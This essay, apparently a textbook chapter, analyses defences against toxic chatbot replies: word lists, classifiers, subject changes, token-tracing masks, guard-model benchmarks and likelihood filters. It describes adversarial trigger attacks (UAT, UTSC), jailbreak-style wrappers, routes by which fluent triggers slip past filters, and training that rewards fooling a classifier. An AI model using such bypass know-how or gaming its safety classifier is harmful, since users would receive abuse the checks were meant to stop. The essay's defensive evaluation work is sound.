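### Subtle abuse and harmless talk about groups

A chatbot can be abusive without using offensive words, so a word list can't block every unsafe reply. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* prevented BlenderBot from using any word on a list of offensive terms. A classifier flagged 10.0% of BlenderBot's replies to Reddit conversations without a word list, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another.

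Language models are better at judging whole conversations, but they can misread tone. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a language model to label discussions between software developers. An annotator rechecked 4,800 conversations that the model had labelled non-toxic and found four toxic ones. Three of the four involved a disagreement in tone over a request closed without a resolution. Of 200 conversations that the model had labelled toxic, seven were non-toxic.

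The study reports a false-negative rate of 0.083% and a false-positive rate of 3.5%, but these figures are the shares of the model's "non-toxic" and "toxic" labels, respectively, that were wrong. The terms normally mean the share of toxic conversations the model missed and the share of harmless ones it flagged. If toxic conversations are rare, four misses could be a sizeable fraction of them. The sample also excluded every conversation that a separate validation step had flagged for review, so it probably contained fewer hard cases.

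A classifier can also make the opposite error and block harmless talk about identity groups. If most of the training comments that mention a religion are abusive, the classifier can learn to treat the religion's name as a sign of toxicity. It may then flag a user who mentions her own faith, or a draft reply to her question about a religious holiday. Dialect can have the same effect. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* cites a 2019 finding that widely used hate-speech datasets associate features of African American English with toxicity. An overall false-positive rate can hide such errors, so an operator needs to measure the rate separately for harmless messages about each group.

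Giving a language model a careful written policy may not solve this. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested whether models follow narrow criteria for what to flag. Some flagged inoffensive text with positive wording or text about events, and they sometimes applied broad ideas of safety instead of the criterion they were given. A policy that allows mentions of a group could fail in the same way.

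Most flags on incoming messages may also be false alarms, because openly hateful messages are rare. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) searched users' messages to chatbots for abusive wording and flagged 0.79% for profanity, 0.086% for insults, 0.023% for threats and 0.010% for hate. Pasted text also causes false alarms, so the study discounted matches in long messages, which often contain books, fiction or code. Without this rule, the number of insult flags rose by a third.

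### Changing the subject

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, a classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If it flags either, the chatbot uses a template to ask whether the user would like to talk about something else, and suggests a topic chosen at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. The user's message and the templated reply both stay in the conversation history, so a trigger can still influence later replies, and the check has to run on every turn.

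The researchers tested the system on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and three people judged each reply. The researchers also counted how often each version of the system changed the subject in ordinary conversation.

| BlenderBot with | Replies judged safe under attack | Subject changes in ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 55.0% | none |
| An earlier classifier, from 2019 | 78.2% | 4.9% |
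| A new safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| A classifier also trained on attack conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| A filter for sensitive topics only | 73.3% | 8.0% |
| The attack-trained classifier and the topic filter | 96.6% | 4.8% |

Training on attacks helped most. The best single classifier learned from about 5,000 conversations in which crowd workers had tried to make chatbots say something offensive, and it left about ten unsafe replies in 180. Adding the topic filter reduced this to about six, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the figures for ordinary conversation are also noisy. Adding a classifier to the topic filter can only give the chatbot more reasons to change the subject, yet the measured rate of subject changes fell from 8.0% to 4.8%, presumably because each version had its own set of conversations.

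The 94.4% is probably higher than this classifier would achieve against a determined adversary. The test conversations came from the same collection effort as its training data. Workers had produced them in advance by provoking a range of chatbots, so nobody was looking for weaknesses in this particular system.

When people compared conversations with and without the attack-trained classifier, they showed no significant preference, with 47% choosing the protected chatbot and 53% the plain one. But these were ordinary conversations, in which the protected chatbot changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies, so we can't infer much about how people feel when it happens to them. Someone who mentions their ethnicity may well take offence if the chatbot responds by suggesting they discuss paddleboarding.

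### Tracing the toxic word and masking its cause

Mehrabi and colleagues wanted a defence that keeps the conversation on topic. It keeps most of the user's message and removes only the part that led to the abuse, in these steps:

1. Toxic-bert scores the draft. If the draft isn't toxic, the chatbot sends it.
2. An explanation tool finds the token in the draft that contributed most to the toxic verdict.
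3. Another tool, LERG, finds the token in the adversary's message that contributed most to the chatbot choosing that word.
4. The defender masks that token in the message and generates a new reply.
5. Toxic-bert scores the new reply. If it is still toxic, the process repeats and masks more tokens.

The third step asks how much each word of the message mattered. A simple way to measure this is to remove token $i$ from the message and see how far the log-probability of the toxic token $y_j$ falls:

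$$\log p(y_j \mid h, u, y_{<j}) - \log p(y_j \mid h, u_{\setminus i}, y_{<j})$$

Here $u_{\setminus i}$ is the message without token $i$, and $y_{<j}$ is the reply up to the toxic token. Suppose the adversary complains about people who buy from breeders, and the draft contains an insult with probability 0.08. If removing "breeders" lowers that to 0.002, a drop of 3.7 nats in log-probability, and removing "buy" lowers it only to 0.06, a drop of 0.3 nats, the defender would mask "breeders" and try again.

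On the automatic attacks, this defence removed 100% of the toxic replies, as measured by Toxic-bert. But the defence continues until Toxic-bert classifies a reply as non-toxic, so the result has to be 100% as long as the process ends. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* warned in 2020 that a system looks perfect if evaluators use the same classifier that it uses internally, and recommended human judgement for such systems.

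The number of masked tokens is more informative, since nothing in the method guarantees that it will be small. Masking one token was always enough for every attack except UAT-LM, where it was enough in almost 90% of cases and the rest needed up to three. However, these results come from few replies. If an attack drew 20 toxic replies and masking one token fixed them all, the true failure rate of masking one token could still be as high as 14%.

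Perspective and the ParlAI safety classifier also flagged fewer replies as toxic after the defence, but the reductions were smaller than with Toxic-bert. One reason is that Toxic-bert is the least sensitive of the three, so some drafts that the others flag never enter the masking process. A new reply can also pass Toxic-bert and still exceed another classifier's threshold.

The same gap appeared in a larger test, in which the researchers had GPT-2 continue 100,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and applied one round of masking. The number of toxic outputs fell by 81% according to Toxic-bert, 31% according to Perspective and 23% according to the safety classifier. The 81% is better evidence than the 100% because the stopping rule doesn't guarantee it when there is only one round.

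The defence changes only the outputs that Toxic-bert flags, so Toxic-bert must have flagged at least 31% of the outputs that Perspective classified as toxic. The remaining 69% could include outputs that Toxic-bert missed and outputs that were still toxic after masking. Using a more sensitive classifier could reduce the number missed, but would probably also mask more harmless messages.

Mehrabi and colleagues also tried the defence on attacks they wrote themselves, and one round removed 70% of the toxic replies. They don't report how many replies this involved, but the lower figure suggests that human-written provocations don't always depend on one word.

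### Why masking the known trigger did worse

The researchers also masked the tokens that the search had planted, though a real defender couldn't identify them. This helped less than tracing. At least a quarter of the toxic replies to every version of UTSC remained, and masking all six trigger tokens removed 71% of the toxic replies to UAT and 77% of those to UAT-LM.

The planted token often isn't the one that causes the abuse. In UTSC, the dialogue model may add a hostile word that contributes more to the defender's toxic reply than the planted token does. Masking the planted token leaves that word in place. Tracing starts from the toxic word in the reply, so it can find the hostile word wherever it came from. Tracing can also be repeated if the new reply is toxic, although this was rarely necessary.

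These comparisons don't show how much of the benefit comes from tracing. The defender might have done nearly as well by masking a random word or by sampling a second reply to the same message. If a message produces a toxic reply 20% of the time, three independently sampled replies will all be toxic less than 1% of the time. Tracing would matter more against a trigger that produces a toxic reply 90% of the time, because all three replies would then be toxic 73% of the time.

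### Human ratings and the limits of masking

Crowd workers rated 27 conversations for each defence, with three workers per conversation. They gave masking the highest scores for relevance and fluency, and most of its relevance ratings were moderate or good. The topic change got poor relevance ratings, which is unsurprising because its replies are designed to leave the subject. Fleiss' kappa for relevance was 0.51 for masking and 0.48 for the topic change, so the workers agreed only moderately.

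A relevant reply may still answer the wrong question if the masked word names what the user was asking about, because the chatbot has to infer it from the rest of the sentence. For example, masking the name of a group could turn a sincere question about discrimination into a vague one about people in general. The ratings came from attacked conversations, so they don't show how often this would happen to ordinary users whose harmless exchanges Toxic-bert flagged by mistake.

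Mehrabi and colleagues point out that their method may fail when no particular word makes a sentence toxic. A reply such as "people like you always end up that way" is contemptuous, but every word in it is ordinary. Toxic-bert may not flag it, in which case the method masks nothing. If it does, many words may contribute to the classification, and the most influential token will explain little of it. Masking several tokens might help, but each mask removes more of what the user said.

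The method also needs the chatbot's probabilities for the tracing step. For closed models, the researchers suggest substituting a more accessible model, but acknowledge that this may work less well. A sensible fallback is to try masking once or twice, then change the subject if the classifier still flags the reply.

### Current guard models

Newer guard models are much larger than Toxic-bert and cover many kinds of harm. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl and colleagues tested 24 systems on prompts and 23 on replies. The systems include specialised guard models and general language models given a short instruction to classify text. The table gives a selection.

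| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% |
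| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |

The results vary widely, and ShieldGemma shows that a detector can have a low false-positive rate without being useful. The false-positive rates of zero are also uncertain, because each was measured on only 300 harmless examples. The 95% interval for Qwen3Guard extends to 1.3%, which would mean 13,000 false alarms in a million harmless messages.

These results overstate how well the same systems would handle abuse in conversation. Waibl and colleagues kept only clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts, and they didn't test attacks that develop over several turns. Hate speech makes up 100 of the 1,100 harmful prompts, but they left it out of the replies because models tend to answer a hateful statement by agreeing with it, without adding new harmful information. That is reasonable for a test about dangerous instructions, but it means the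 reply scores don't cover agreement with offensive statements, the failure that Baheti and colleagues found in DialoGPT.

ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, is closer to ordinary conversation. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Llama Guard 4 has an F1 score of only 51.3 on it, compared with 70.8 for WildGuard and 82.8 for Qwen3Guard 8B in its more permissive "loose" mode. The score can be written as

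$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the toxic messages caught, $FP$ the false alarms and $FN$ the misses. A score of 51.3 therefore means about 1.9 errors for every toxic message caught, and a score of 82.8 means about 0.4. For replies, the closest comparison is BeaverTails, a set of answers to risky questions. Llama Guard 4 scores 68.6 there, or about 0.9 errors per harmful reply caught. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 86.6, or about 0.3.

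Qwen3Guard's developers produced these figures, and they chose the better of its two modes for each test. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, while loose mode counts it as safe. The 8B model scores 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode on ToxicChat, but 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode on Aegis. Choosing the better mode each time gives an average of 90.0 over the seven English prompt tests. Using either mode throughout gives about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard. The lower average is the fairer guide because an operator has to choose a mode before knowing which messages will arrive. The strict mode that did best in *BELLS-O* may also be the wrong one for a chatbot used mostly for casual conversation.

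Some specialised detectors also respond to form more than content, much like a likelihood filter. Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in role-play, encodings and other techniques typical of jailbreaks. The median dedicated jailbreak detector flagged 50.4% of these requests, while the median general language model flagged 14.2%. Within a model family, newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks.

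### Training the chatbot to reply safely

An operator can also train the chatbot to draft fewer toxic replies. The simplest approach is to clean the training data. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* removed every exchange in which a classifier flagged either side, which left 70% of the data. The classifier then flagged 5.8% of the resulting model's replies to Reddit conversations, down from 15.9%. But a model trained without hostile messages hasn't learned how to answer them, and dialogue models often copy words from the message they are replying to.

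The researchers therefore kept the hostile messages in the training data and replaced the replies with changes of subject. On the 180 attack conversations, people judged 75.6% of this model's replies safe, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier ran alongside an ordinary BlenderBot. The trained model gave nearly twice as many unsafe replies. A version trained from scratch did almost perfectly in an automatic test on Reddit conversations, where a classifier flagged only 0.1% of its replies, but it changed the subject in 97.2% of them. Under attack, only 68.3% of its replies were safe.

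The sharp drop in Llama 3.1's toxic output after chat tuning showed that modern safety training is more effective. The Qwen team found that safety-trained models rarely produce unsafe text, so it used base models to write many of the unsafe replies in Qwen3Guard's training data. When Qwen3Guard checks replies from a safety-trained chatbot, the chatbot's rare failures may look different from a base model's abuse, and the guard model would have had less training on them.

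Guard models can also help with safety training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes using one to reward safer replies during reinforcement learning, and Qwen3Guard's developers say this made a model substantially safer while keeping it helpful. Like a search for triggers, training against a classifier can reward text that merely fools it, so a different classifier or human judges should assess the result. A reply check that uses the same guard model will miss some of the unsafe replies that training failed to penalize.

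### Where a likelihood filter still helps

A likelihood filter can reduce the workload of a classifier that needs more compute. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this with two early versions of Llama Guard and 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. On its own, the first version took 0.55 seconds per prompt and caught 85% of the attacks. Its precision was 77%, which implies that it flagged about 1.1% of the harmless prompts. The second version caught 67% of the attacks and flagged about 0.7% of the harmless prompts.

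They then sent a prompt to Llama Guard only if a detector that needs less compute had flagged it. When their entropy detector screened the prompts, the first version of Llama Guard examined 42.2% fewer of them, and the whole system's F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.81 for Llama Guard alone. A windowed perplexity filter reduced calls to Llama Guard by 18.2%, with an F1 score of 0.81. They chose the detectors' thresholds after comparing results on the same prompts, so the reductions might be smaller in normal use.

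This arrangement is risky against fluent triggers because messages with low scores skip the better check. If fluent triggers score like ordinary messages, roughly 42% of them would bypass Llama Guard too. The saving is also worth less than before. Waibl and colleagues put the cost of Qwen3Guard 8B at about $0.13 per 1,000 prompts when handled one at a time and $0.004 in batches. At the batch price, checking a million messages costs about $4, so there is little reason to skip any.

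A likelihood filter is more useful as an extra check, where messages that pass it must still pass the others. It can stop gibberish triggers, including those an adversary has optimised against the guard model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested some triggers of this kind and found that they lowered Llama Guard's detection rate. To get past both checks, the adversary needs fluent text that also fools the guard model. If 0.1% of ordinary messages exceed the filter's threshold, adding the filter raises the overall false-positive rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

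How much a likelihood filter adds to a reply check depends on the attack. Suppose the two make independent errors, and the reply check catches 90% of toxic replies. If 1,000 gibberish triggers would draw 200 toxic replies, the reply check alone misses 20. Adding a likelihood filter that stops 99% of the triggers lowers that to 0.2 on average. If 1,000 mild, fluent triggers would draw 80 toxic replies, the reply check alone misses 8, and adding a likelihood filter that stops 5% of the triggers lowers that only to 7.6 on average.
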